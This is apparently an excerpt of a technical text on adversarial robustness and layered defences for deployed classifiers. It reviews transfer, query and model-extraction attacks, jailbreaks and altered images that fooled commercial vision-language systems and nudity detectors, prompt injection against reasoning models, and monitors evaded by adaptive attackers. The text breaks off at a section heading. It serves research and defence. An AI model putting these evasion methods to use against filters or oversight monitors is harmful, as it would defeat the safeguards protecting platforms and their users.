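Engineers who build machine safety systems distinguish redundancy from independence. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on experience at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, says that two barriers are independent only if the failure of one does not substantially raise the chance that the other fails when needed. Using different designs can help but does not guarantee independence.

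*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts a well-known software experiment in which Knight and Leveson had programmers write separate versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, apparently because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the difficult places. It also cites a later study that found the same pattern in programs written by twelve AI models. A majority vote among five of them improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their failures were independent.

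Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured both kinds of pair directly on 560 dangerous actions that an AI agent might attempt, such as deleting a database. The layers were a list of fixed text rules and several language models acting as judges. No attacker adapted to the layers.

| Pair | Miss rates alone | Joint misses if independent | Measured joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
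| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The identity puts ρ for the two judges at about 0.43. Yang estimates that two judges gave as much protection as about 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and the rules with one judge as much as about 1.9 to 2.1. Using judges from different companies helped little. The rules and the judge seem to have failed differently because the rules match patterns in the text and use no model. But only seven of the 560 actions got past both, so the true rate of joint failure could plausibly be from 0.5% to 2.6%, and Yang says the data do not establish that the two fail independently.

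A layer's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much it added to the other layers. An extra set of rules reduced the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth, but the judges already stopped every additional action it caught. The rules also missed 52.9% of a set of actions from areas they had not been written for, even though no attacker was trying to evade them.

Detectors that depend on the same signal share a more obvious weakness. Several detectors of AI-generated images pass each image through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, and measure how well the copy matches. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) found that one attack on this measurement worked against all the detectors that used it. The attack also worked on ensembles of autoencoders, even when the attacker had used an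 autoencoder outside the ensemble.

Layers are more likely to fail differently when they use different evidence, as an image classifier and a monitor of account history do. Stacking helps even more if beating one layer makes the other harder to beat. There is a hint of this in Zizzo and colleagues' results, where attackers had somewhat less success against the network when they also hid from the detector. Combining query monitoring with a randomised defence might have a similar effect. Submitting the same image repeatedly can eventually beat a randomised defence, but a monitor that rejects near-copies would force the attacker to start from a different photograph each time. This is an argument rather than a test result, and Feng and colleagues' attacks show how often such monitors fail once attackers adapt to them.

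Layers that fail independently on ordinary attacks can still fail together against an attacker who adapts to them. The identity treats attacks as draws from a fixed population, which ρ describes, but an adaptive attacker chooses the inputs. Suppose that a million altered versions of a photograph lie within the perturbation budget and would fool the classifier, and that two detectors each miss 1% of them independently. Both detectors will miss about 100 of the versions. A static attacker who submits one version at random has a one in 10,000 chance of success, but a white-box attacker who can search efficiently needs to find only one of the 100. The layers stop that attacker only if no version gets past all of them, and a low average miss rate does not show this.

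## Why keeping a model secret does not protect it

Many of the attacks that broke the defences above used the model's parameters. Hiding the parameters makes attacks harder, but researchers have found several ways around it. They have used public models to build adversarial inputs that also fool the hidden model, searched for such inputs by sending it queries, and used its answers to copy some or all of the model.

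### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have long advised against relying on a secret design. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher. Two of them were that the system should not need secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble, and that correspondents should be able to change the key at will. By secrecy he meant hiding the tables, codebooks or machines that every user needs, not the key.

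Kerckhoffs argued against relying on a secret codebook because, if many people hold it, the enemy may capture it in any battle that one of them fights in. He recalled that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French general Suchet and used it to help his compatriots retake Mequinenza and Lérida. Officers who lose a key can agree on another, but if a codebook leaks, someone has to write and distribute a new one. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

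Some of Kerckhoffs's contemporaries thought a cipher needed to hold for only three or four hours, because military orders soon go out of date. Kerckhoffs replied that an enemy who had broken one message could immediately read every later message in the same key. He also thought it unwise to count on changing keys during a long campaign. Operators of classifiers face a similar problem, since an attacker who finds a way to fool a model can keep using that method until somebody notices and changes the model.

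A classifier's parameters are the closest thing it has to a cryptographic key, and the operator can replace them by retraining. Changing a key makes the old one useless, but retraining protects less because the new classifier usually makes many of the same mistakes. Gradient masking has a related weakness. It hides the gradients that show an attacker how to change an input, but the model remains vulnerable to the same inputs.

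### Building the attack on a public model

An attacker can build an adversarial input on a surrogate model and rely on transfer to fool the hidden one. The surrogates in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* were public CLIP image encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers that represents its content. The researchers used PGD, mostly at a budget of 8/255, to alter one picture so that its numbers resembled those of another. They then gave the altered pictures to commercial systems that answer questions about images, without knowing those systems' architectures or parameters.

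In one test, the attackers altered photographs of ten public figures so that each would pass for each of the other nine, producing 90 images. The table shows how often each system named the person they chose, and how often it failed to name the person actually shown.

| System | Named the attackers' choice | Failed to name the real person |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48.9% | 87.8% |
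| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% | 84.4% |

In another test, the researchers altered ten explicit images to resemble harmless objects. Three image generators had refused to redraw any of the originals, but accepted 70% to 100% of the altered versions, depending on the generator and the type of object. The paper's headline success rate of 22% to 100% covers both tests.

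That range does not cover Claude Opus 4.6, which refuses to identify people and was not one of the image generators. Claude did take part in a smaller test with eight altered photographs of historical events, in which the researchers asked each system five times whether each event was real. Claude called the event fake in 37.5% of its answers, GPT-5.4 in 67.5% and Grok 4.2 in 97.5%. Eight photographs are too few to rank the systems with much confidence, but all three were fooled at least some of the time.

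The most important result for operators of ordinary classifiers is that two commercial nudity detectors failed to flag any of the altered images. They had flagged the ten originals with average confidence of 99.5% and 98.4%, but both rated the altered versions neutral with average confidence above 90%. A confidence threshold would therefore have stopped few of them, if any.

The attack was less reliable on images that contained prominent text. Altering only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article failed against every system, apparently because the systems relied on the article's text. Altering the whole screenshot worked, but not when the question drew attention to the text. Pictures of medicine boxes needed a budget of 32/255, four times the usual one. Even the smaller changes can leave faint patterns that an attentive person might notice in a high-resolution image.

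Attackers can also try different images in a private account and discard the failures before using one in public. If each attempt independently had a 22% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 92% of the time, although some pairs of faces are harder to confuse than others.

### Why models share weaknesses

Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that images contain faint patterns that people do not notice but that help predict the label. Different models trained on similar images tend to learn the same patterns, so a change that disturbs them can fool several models at once.

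The weighted sum from the beginning shows how much an attacker can gain from even modest similarity between the surrogate and the target. Suppose both models are weighted sums over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, with weights of magnitude 0.01. An attacker who knew the target's weights could move its score by 0.96 at a budget of 8/255. An attacker who has only the surrogate changes each value according to the sign of the surrogate's weight. If the two models' weights have the same sign for 58% of the values, the changes help on those values and hurt on the other 42%, so the target's score moves by 16% of 0.96, or about 0.15. This is roughly nine times the effect of random noise.

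Using more surrogates helps the attacker find the patterns they share. Suppose the data favours one sign for each weight, and each model independently learns that sign 70% of the time. Any two models then agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the signs. The majority sign among nine surrogates is the favoured one 90% of the time and matches the target's sign 66% of the time, which doubles the score shift to about 0.31. Unlimited surrogates would raise it only to 0.39, because the target itself has the unfavoured sign for about 30% of its weights.

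Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, tested this with up to 64 image classifiers as surrogates. They tried to make seven other classifiers mistake ImageNet-style photographs for a chosen object, at a budget of 8/255. The success rate fitted the formula

success rate = α · log T + C

where T is the number of surrogates, and α and C depend on the target model and the chosen object. Each doubling of T therefore adds about the same number of percentage points. The formula must fail eventually, since no rate can exceed 100%, and the simple example above suggests that the gains may shrink well before then.

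With more surrogates, the perturbations also looked more like the object the attackers had chosen. This supports the idea that the surrogates share meaningful patterns, and that using more surrogates makes those patterns easier to separate from each model's quirks. Liu and colleagues found that simply averaging the gradients of many models could make the attack stall, because the gradients often conflicted. The regular gains appeared only with methods that deal with this conflict.

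They also report gains of more than 20 points against two adversarially trained networks and more than 30 points against DiffPure, and describe this as breaking state-of-the-art defences. That overstates the result for adversarial training, because both networks were trained with early methods that used single-step attacks. The test provides little evidence about networks trained with PGD.

The researchers then used 12 CLIP encoders to attack nine systems that describe images. An attack counted as successful if the description mentioned the chosen object. The table shows results for six of the systems, all from 2024 or earlier, averaged over five objects.

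| System | Parameters public? | Success at 8/255 | Success at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 47% | 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 38% | 73% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | No | 32% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-VL 7B | Yes | 44% | 84% |
| Pixtral Large | Yes | 39% | 78% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | Yes | 38% | 79% |

The paper's claim of over 90% success against GPT-4o holds only at the larger budget, and not for every object. When the chosen object was a car, the rate was 52%.

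Secrecy made no clear difference to how often transferred attacks succeeded. At 8/255, the average success rate was 45% for the six commercial systems and 40% for the three with public parameters. At 16/255, the averages were 82% and 80%. But the comparison leaves out the main advantage of secrecy, because the attackers treated every system as a black box. Somebody attacking Llama could use its parameters directly and would probably do much better.

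### Searching with queries

An attacker without a good surrogate can search for adversarial inputs by querying the target itself. The number of queries needed depends mainly on how much each answer reveals. If the service returns exact scores, the attacker can see whether a small change made the correct class slightly less likely. If it returns only a label, most small changes have no visible effect, and the attacker learns something only near the boundary between two classes.

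Square Attack, the black-box part of AutoAttack, uses the classifier's output scores and makes random changes, each confined to a square of the image. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues published it in 2020. In the original paper's ImageNet tests, it needed an average of 73 queries against a ResNet-50, with a median of 11. These tests used ordinary networks and an L∞ budget of 0.05, more than three times the usual 4/255, so the attack would need many more queries against a robust classifier or with a tighter budget.

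The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced in 2018, needs only the classifier's predicted labels. It starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and moves it towards the original in small steps, keeping only those after which the classifier is still wrong. Running it to convergence took about 1.2 million queries per image on a ResNet-50, although an attacker who accepts a larger change can stop earlier. Later label-based attacks make better use of each query. HopSkipJump, from 2019, estimates the direction of the boundary from batches of queries, and its inventors reported results after 1,000 to 20,000 queries.

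Even the slower search could be affordable. In 2016 Google set a minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries on its prediction service. At that price, 73 queries would cost about four cents and 1.2 million would cost $600. The expense matters much less to someone who needs to get a single image through than to someone who wants to upload thousands of different banned photographs.

### Copying a model through its interface

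An attacker can also use a service's answers to reconstruct its model, which researchers call extraction. This is easiest with simple models. A logistic regression with two classes multiplies each input number by a weight, adds a constant b, and converts the total into a confidence p. The conversion is reversible:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = w_1·x_1 + … + w_d·x_d + b

Each query gives one linear equation, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough to find all d weights and the constant b. For example, three queries can reveal a model with two inputs. If it returns 26.9% for (0, 0), then b is −1. If it returns 73.1% for (1, 0), the weighted sum plus b is 1, so the first weight is 2. If it returns 11.9% for (0, 1), that total is −2, so the second weight is −1.

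Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tried to extract models that they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's and BigML's services. Decision trees don't provide equations that can be solved for the model's parameters, so they used the confidence values to identify the path each input had taken through the tree.

| Service and model | Training data | Queries | Time |
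|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon, logistic regression | Adult | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML, decision tree | German credit | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML, decision tree | Steak survey | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

Each copy gave the same answer as the original on every input tested. BigML charged $0.10 to $5 per 1,000 queries, so the largest of these attacks would have cost about $0.40 to $20.

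Large neural networks are much harder to copy exactly. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) recovered only the final layer of two OpenAI models. The final layer of such a model turns a few thousand internal numbers into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, which may have 100,000 entries. Every list of scores is therefore a mixture of a few thousand fixed patterns. Once the researchers had collected more lists than there were patterns, further lists were combinations of earlier ones. This revealed the number of patterns, which is the model's internal width, and then the patterns themselves, though mixed together in an unknown way.

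OpenAI gave permission for the tests and confirmed the widths. The researchers did not extract the final layers of the last three models in the table, so the costs listed for those layers are estimates.

| Model | Internal width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 |
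| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 |

Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the method beyond one layer, and they see no immediate practical consequences of learning that layer. OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The result shows that an interface can leak exact parameters, but it is weak evidence that anyone could steal a whole language model this way.

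Smaller secrets can leak too, such as the hidden settings that control how a language model chooses its next word. *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (2023) estimates that about 400,000 short queries would reveal these settings. At the prices of the time, this would have cost between $0.80 and $40, depending on the version of GPT-3.

An attacker who wants to evade a classifier rarely needs an exact copy, because a model that usually agrees with the target can serve as a surrogate. The attacker can train this surrogate on the target's answers. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) gives the costs of imitating commercial embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can compare meanings. Collecting the training answers cost roughly $68 from Cohere or $88 from OpenAI, and renting a graphics processor to train the larger imitation cost about $198, so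 the total stayed under $300. Tramèr and colleagues warned in 2016 that copying a model through its answers could be a first step towards evading spam, malware and fraud detectors.

### What secrecy does buy

Hiding the parameters forces an attacker to use methods that are less reliable or need more queries. A white-box attacker at the usual budgets succeeds on nearly every image against an ordinary network. In the test of public figures, attackers using transfer alone got the name they wanted in only 22% to 54% of cases. Secrecy helps most when the attacker needs one particular wrong answer out of many, and less for a filter with only two answers, because any mistake on a banned image is the one the attacker wants.

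Returning less information also slows attackers down. Without confidence values, Tramèr and colleagues could still build copies that agreed with the original on more than 99% of inputs, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries. A hundredfold increase would raise their smallest attack from 650 queries to 65,000, which would cost about $33 at Google's minimum price. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, hiding the word probabilities raised the number of queries needed to recover each score about 15-fold, from 0.25 to 3.7.

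These restrictions also inconvenience legitimate customers. Some use confidence scores to decide which answers a person should check. Others control the form of a model's output with the setting that raises or lowers the scores of chosen words, which the attack on the final layer exploited. Carlini and colleagues suggest letting customers either change word scores or see the resulting probabilities, but not both in the same query.

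Query limits work best against attacks that need many queries. At 1,000 queries a day, an attack that needs 1.2 million would take more than three years from one account, but 12 days from 100 accounts. An attack that needs 73 would finish on the first day. The operator can also monitor for runs of similar queries, though adaptive attackers have evaded such monitors.

Secrecy about a model's origins can help too. Cohere's embedding model was easier to imitate than OpenAI's, probably because it was based on a variant of BERT, the public model the imitators also started from. *Can't Hide Behind the API* therefore recommends starting from a model that attackers cannot easily guess. This takes little effort if the operator has a suitable alternative, but it does not remove the weaknesses that models share because they learned from similar data.

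Secrecy also protects a model much better against some attacks than others. An image jailbreak is a picture altered to make a model ignore its safety rules, and these transfer unreliably between models. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, changes that cause misrecognition transfer more consistently because they act on low-level visual representations that different architectures share. A jailbreak has to change how the model responds to the image, which probably depends more on how its developer trained it. Secrecy is therefore likely to protect a filter that recognises objects less than it protects a model's refusal rules.

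Secrecy also keeps outsiders from examining a system and finding its faults. Kerckhoffs wanted military schools to teach ciphers openly, partly so that officers would learn to avoid the mistakes that revealed the keys of even the best systems.

### Fresh randomness for each query

Some defences rely on a secret that works more like a key. For example, a service might resize every image to a hidden size before classifying it. If the size never changes, each query gives an attacker more evidence about it, and a single leak exposes it permanently. If the service instead picks a new size at random for each query, an attacker who knows the entire method still cannot predict the next size.

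Randomly resizing each input image fits Kerckhoffs's principle, but keeping the size secret protects the classifier only if the attack's success depends on it. An altered image that fools the classifier at 95% of the possible sizes will succeed 95% of the time, even if the attacker doesn't know the size. Athalye and colleagues found such images in their attack on random resizing. If success does depend on the size, the attacker can still resubmit the image to get a new random size.

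Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over the model's answers on noisy copies of an image, depends on fresh noise. Its certificate holds against an attacker who knows the model and the amount of noise, but assumes the attacker cannot predict the noise added to each copy. An operator who fixes the random seed to make answers reproducible loses this protection, because an attacker who learns the seed can search for an image on which the wrong label wins the vote with that noise.

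The secret value in the Blacklight query monitor falls between a hidden design and fresh randomness, because it stays the same between queries but the operator can replace it without retraining. Even so, Feng and colleagues' adaptive attackers got past the monitor without learning the value.

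## Why a larger model is not automatically a robust one

Secrecy slows attackers down without stopping them, so an operator with money to spend might try a larger model instead. Developers can scale a model by adding parameters and training it in the ordinary way, by using more compute (arithmetic operations) for adversarial training, or by letting the model compute for longer before it answers each input. Larger networks usually have higher clean accuracy, but adding parameters alone is an unreliable defence against adversarial inputs.

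### More parameters with ordinary training

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues turned language models of many sizes into text classifiers and attacked them. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. Pythia suits the comparison because every model in the family was trained on the same text. The researchers replaced each model's last layer with one that outputs a class, then trained the classifier on 20,000 labelled examples.

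The strongest attack tested, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds ten tokens (words or word fragments) to the end of a text. It uses the model's gradients to find promising replacements for single tokens, keeps the best one and repeats. The attacker needs the model's parameters and builds a separate ending for each text.

| Task | What the classifier decides | Attack success as Pythia grew |
|---|---|---|
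| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | Fell from almost 100% to under 20% |
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | Rose between 124 million and 6.7 billion parameters |
| WordLength | Whether the first word is longer than the second | No clear change |

The attack's strength differed between tasks, so only the trend within each row is meaningful. Among the Qwen2.5 classifiers, the larger ones resisted the attack somewhat better on IMDB but not on Spam. Clean accuracy did not predict this, since the smallest and largest Pythia models both classified at least 98% of unaltered Spam messages correctly.

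Howe and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 chat models were steadily better at refusing harmful requests. But those models had already received safety training, so size alone may not explain the improvement. Other results for language models are mixed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) cites one study that found no relation between size and resistance to jailbreaks within model families of 7 to 70 billion parameters, and another in which larger models needed fewer examples of bad behaviour in the prompt before they copied it.

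Each attack on a larger model takes more compute, because GCG runs the model many times. Attacks on the larger Pythia models also needed more steps, though attacks on the Qwen2.5 models needed about the same number at every size. But the operator also needs more compute to run a larger model on every legitimate input.

The evidence for size looks much stronger in Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. They tested 36 image models and fitted the formula

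attack success rate (in %) = 141.18 − 13.39 · log₁₀(number of parameters)

A model with 25 million parameters would have an attack success rate of about 42%, and one with 250 million about 29%. Ten times as much training data was associated with a drop of only 3.2 points. Since larger models usually have more training data, the researchers also fitted size and data together. In that fit, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a drop of 12.5 points, and a tenfold increase in data with a drop of 0.5 points.

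Zimmerli and colleagues tested classifiers against random colour changes, geometric patterns laid over the image, manipulated objects, corruptions such as noise, and artistic versions of the objects. None of these tests searches for the change that would fool a particular model, and they say future work should use gradient-based attacks to check whether the trend holds. Their formula is therefore useful for predicting how well a classifier performs on damaged or unusual photographs, but not how well it performs under PGD.

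Even on these tests, training could matter more than size. After the researchers trained a ResNet-50, one of their smaller models, on images covered with geometric patterns, it came close to human accuracy on such images. An ordinary ResNet-50 did badly even when the pattern was faint. The improvement did not carry over to patterns in unfamiliar colours.

### Why smooth fitting needs many parameters

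There is also a theoretical reason to want a large model. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that fitting training data smoothly can take far more parameters than merely fitting it.

The usual measure of smoothness is the Lipschitz constant, L. A function with constant L never changes its output by more than L times the distance its input moves. Suppose a classifier outputs +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and its answer changes when the output crosses zero. If L is 1, an attacker must move a cat photograph a distance of at least 1 to change the answer. If L is 10, a distance of 0.1 may be enough.

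Take n training examples, each with d input numbers, and a model with p parameters. If the model fits the examples closely, then, ignoring constants and logarithms,

L is at least √(n · d / p)

To fit the examples at all, the model needs roughly n parameters. To keep L near 1, it needs roughly n · d.

The proof assumes that the labels are partly random and that the model fits them more closely than it could without memorising some of the randomness. It also assumes isoperimetry, a property of bell-curve data in many dimensions: any smooth function has nearly the same value at almost every point. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

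1. Choose one smooth function before seeing the data. Its output barely varies from one example to the next, so it is very unlikely to match n partly random labels. The probability is about e^(−nd/L²).
2. A model with p parameters can represent about e^p functions that differ noticeably from one another.
3. For at least one of them to match the labels, there must be enough functions to make up for the tiny probability. So p has to be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the bound above.

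CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so n · d is about 154 million. By this estimate, a network with 1.5 million parameters that fits all the images would have an L of at least 10, and 154 million parameters would lower the minimum to 1. The estimate is crude because it leaves out constants and photographs vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways.

The bound limits how smooth a small model can be, but it doesn't guarantee that a large one will be smooth. A smooth fit may exist with enough parameters, but ordinary training only rewards correct answers and may produce a much steeper one. RobustBench lists an ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10, an image network with about 36 million parameters, at 0.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. It lists an adversarially trained network of the same design and size at 67.31%, and nearly all of the difference comes from training.

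Whether a model needs n · d parameters depends on the data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the original result's assumption about the inputs and proves only that L is at least about √(n / p), so roughly n parameters may be enough for some kinds of data. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), other researchers have extended the original result from squared error to the losses commonly used to train classifiers.

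### More compute for adversarial training

Adversarial training does reward a smooth fit, so a larger model should have more to gain from it. It does gain, but slowly.

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, adversarially trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, with about 36 to 266 million parameters. They also varied the number of attack steps, the loss, the length of training and whether to add a million synthetic images. Among the best networks at each level of compute, robust accuracy grew as compute to the power 0.01. At that rate, doubling the compute would raise robust accuracy from 60% to 60.4%, and a hundredfold increase would raise it to about 62.8%.

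Training details mattered more than model size. The researchers copied a published recipe with a reported robust accuracy of 63.58% but got only 59.92%, although they had checked their code carefully. They trained each network once and had no confidence intervals, so their exponent for how robustness scales with size is imprecise. Robustness improved faster with size when they added a million synthetic images, which is very few by later standards.

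Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, went up to 300 million synthetic images. Theirs is the network with 73.71% robust accuracy that RobustBench ranked first in 2026. To plan it, they trained smaller networks on datasets of different sizes and fitted

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. They let B and E depend on how closely the synthetic images resembled real ones.

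According to the fit, developers with good synthetic images should increase model size and dataset size at about the same rate. The previous record holder, with 267 million parameters and 70.69% robust accuracy, was too large for its training data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same training compute on a network with 79 million parameters and more images, and reached 71.59%. The smaller network also takes less compute to run.

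The same fit predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% however much compute developers use. Reaching human performance, which the researchers also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations. That is about a billion times as many as their best network needed, and 25,000 data-centre processors would take some 3,000 years to perform them.

### Images that no longer fit their labels

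Part of the predicted limit may come from the test itself. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 CIFAR-10 images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network, and asked three people and GPT-4 to classify them. The people gave the original label to about 64% of the images on average. Assuming they would classify the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

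The researchers judged an image valid if at least two of the four raters chose its original label, or if one did so with high confidence, which left 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, the network and most raters chose the same wrong class because the attack had altered the image to resemble that class, for example by making a cat look something like a bird. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

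This is a useful correction to the benchmark, but the study was small. Its three participants belonged to the research team and knew the images came from an attack. They also misclassified some of the unaltered versions, which are only 32 by 32 pixels, so the attack did not cause all of their mistakes.

The agreement between the human figure and the predicted plateau is suggestive, but the prediction extrapolates far beyond any network the researchers trained. It also covers only one network design and one training recipe, and a large transformer that Wu and colleagues later trained has already reached 74.97% with a different design. The human figure could change too. Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that images built to fool a robust network fool people more easily, so attacks on a better network might produce even more invalid images.

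Large-scale adversarial training has also worked on larger photographs. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 ImageNet network with about a billion parameters, trained on about five billion examples. Its robust accuracy at 4/255 was 71%, more than ten points above earlier work, and its clean accuracy was 83.9%. So scale helps when combined with adversarial training, although few operators could afford a training run of that size.

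### Doubling the compute on both sides

Howe and colleagues also adversarially trained their text classifiers. In each round they attacked 200 more texts, added the attacked texts to a pool, and trained on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and from unaltered data. On several tasks, five rounds reduced attack success from above 90% to below 20%. The larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more compute that they needed more in total.

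Canale reanalysed the Pythia data under a preregistered plan and measured the compute needed to bring GCG's success rate on Spam down to 10% or less. This compute grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). Between 7.6 million and 2.6 billion parameters, the model grows about 340-fold and the compute for the defence about 33-fold. The compute for the original training grows in proportion to size, so the defence's share falls from about 0.3% to 0.03%.

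These figures may overstate the larger models' advantage. The smallest model went through 60 rounds of training and the largest only 5, with attacks that grew stronger at different speeds, which probably inflated the compute figures for the small models. The result also depends on the training attack. When the researchers trained on random tokens instead of GCG, GCG's success rate stayed above 10% for every model.

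Howe and colleagues then measured how much compute an attacker needs to succeed on 2% of Spam texts as the defender uses more compute for adversarial training. At every model size, doubling the defender's compute increased the compute the attacker needed, but less than doubled it. For example, if the attacker's compute grows as the square root of the defender's, the defender has to quadruple its own compute to double the attacker's. The increase came closer to doubling as the models grew. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more compute than defending it, but the largest model in these tests was far smaller than today's commercial models.

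The defender also trains only once, whereas the attacker needs compute for every text. On Spam, Howe and colleagues used 0.001% of the original training compute for the defence. Attackers who used a tenth of that amount on each text then succeeded less than 10% of the time, compared with 50% before the defence. An attacker who needs only one message to get through can try several texts and use about as much compute as the defender. A spammer who has to alter thousands of messages separately would use hundreds of times more, unless one ending works on many of them.

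Size helped most when the attack differed slightly from the one used in training, which added tokens at the end of a text. When the attacker inserted the tokens near the end instead, the larger models kept most of their robustness, while the smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the attacker put the tokens at the beginning, adversarial training did not reliably protect a model of any size.

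### More compute for each answer

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and the operator can let it write more. Zaremba and colleagues tested whether writing more steps makes OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage written by an attacker, who tried to make it answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer.

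For a given attack, the success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In some cases the rate rose at first, probably because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions. The researchers had not trained the models against these attacks. Longer reasoning also tends to improve ordinary answers, whereas adversarial training usually reduces clean accuracy.

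Researchers asked 40 people to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. They then tried the successful prompts from each level at the other levels.

| Level of reasoning | Lowest | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

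The highest level of reasoning roughly doubled the attackers' work. The middle levels are hard to tell apart because each average is based on only 20 successful prompts.

More reasoning did not help when the rules were ambiguous, because attackers could rephrase a request until answering it no longer clearly broke a rule. It also helped little with altered images. The researchers gave a version of o1 photographs that others had altered, at a budget of 16/255, to fool Google's Bard. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) recounts that 46% of these images fooled the model at first and 39% still did at the highest level of reasoning. This was a static attack designed for a different system, so an adaptive attacker would probably do better.

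McDonald and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps only if the model can already make sense of the attacked input. They tested this on three versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. A PGD attacker altered an image to make the model produce a chosen insult. In some tests, the researchers also told the model to ignore any text in the image. The table shows the attacker's loss after 300 steps, which is higher when the model is less likely to produce the insult.

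| Adversarial training | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| Image encoder only | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Image encoder and instruction training | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The instruction helped only the version with the most adversarial training. Each figure averages two runs, but the gap in the last row is large. In another test, a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model gained little from longer reasoning on attacked images until researchers adversarially trained the part that processes images. Longer reasoning therefore can't replace adversarial training for an image classifier, but it may help more after that training.

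Reasoning also gives attackers something new to target. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to fool. An operator can watch for reasoning that is unusually short or unusually long. At most settings, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of inputs that took the most reasoning than on typical ones, apparently because the model got stuck in unproductive loops.

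Longer reasoning can also make a model less robust if attackers see the intermediate steps. Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that it made open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 more robust while the steps stayed hidden, but consistently less robust once attackers could read them. This makes sense if the attacker wants forbidden text to appear anywhere in the output, because every extra step is another chance to produce it. Hiding the steps helps, but Wu and Xiang warn that attackers can sometimes extract them, and that a model which uses tools while it reasons may be vulnerable even when the steps stay hidden.

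## Designing a layered defence for a deployed classifier

An operator who combines several defences has to decide how strict each should be and what to do when one flags an input. These choices affect one another, which is easiest to see in a complete example.

A hypothetical platform receives 1,000,000 photographs a day and uses a classifier to block those that break the platform's rules, mostly for nudity. On a typical day, 100 of the photographs are banned images that attackers have altered so that the classifier accepts them. The other 999,900 include some unaltered banned images, which the classifier handles as usual. A team can review 2,000 suspicious images a day, and we assume for simplicity that its decisions are always right.

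### Who attacks, and how

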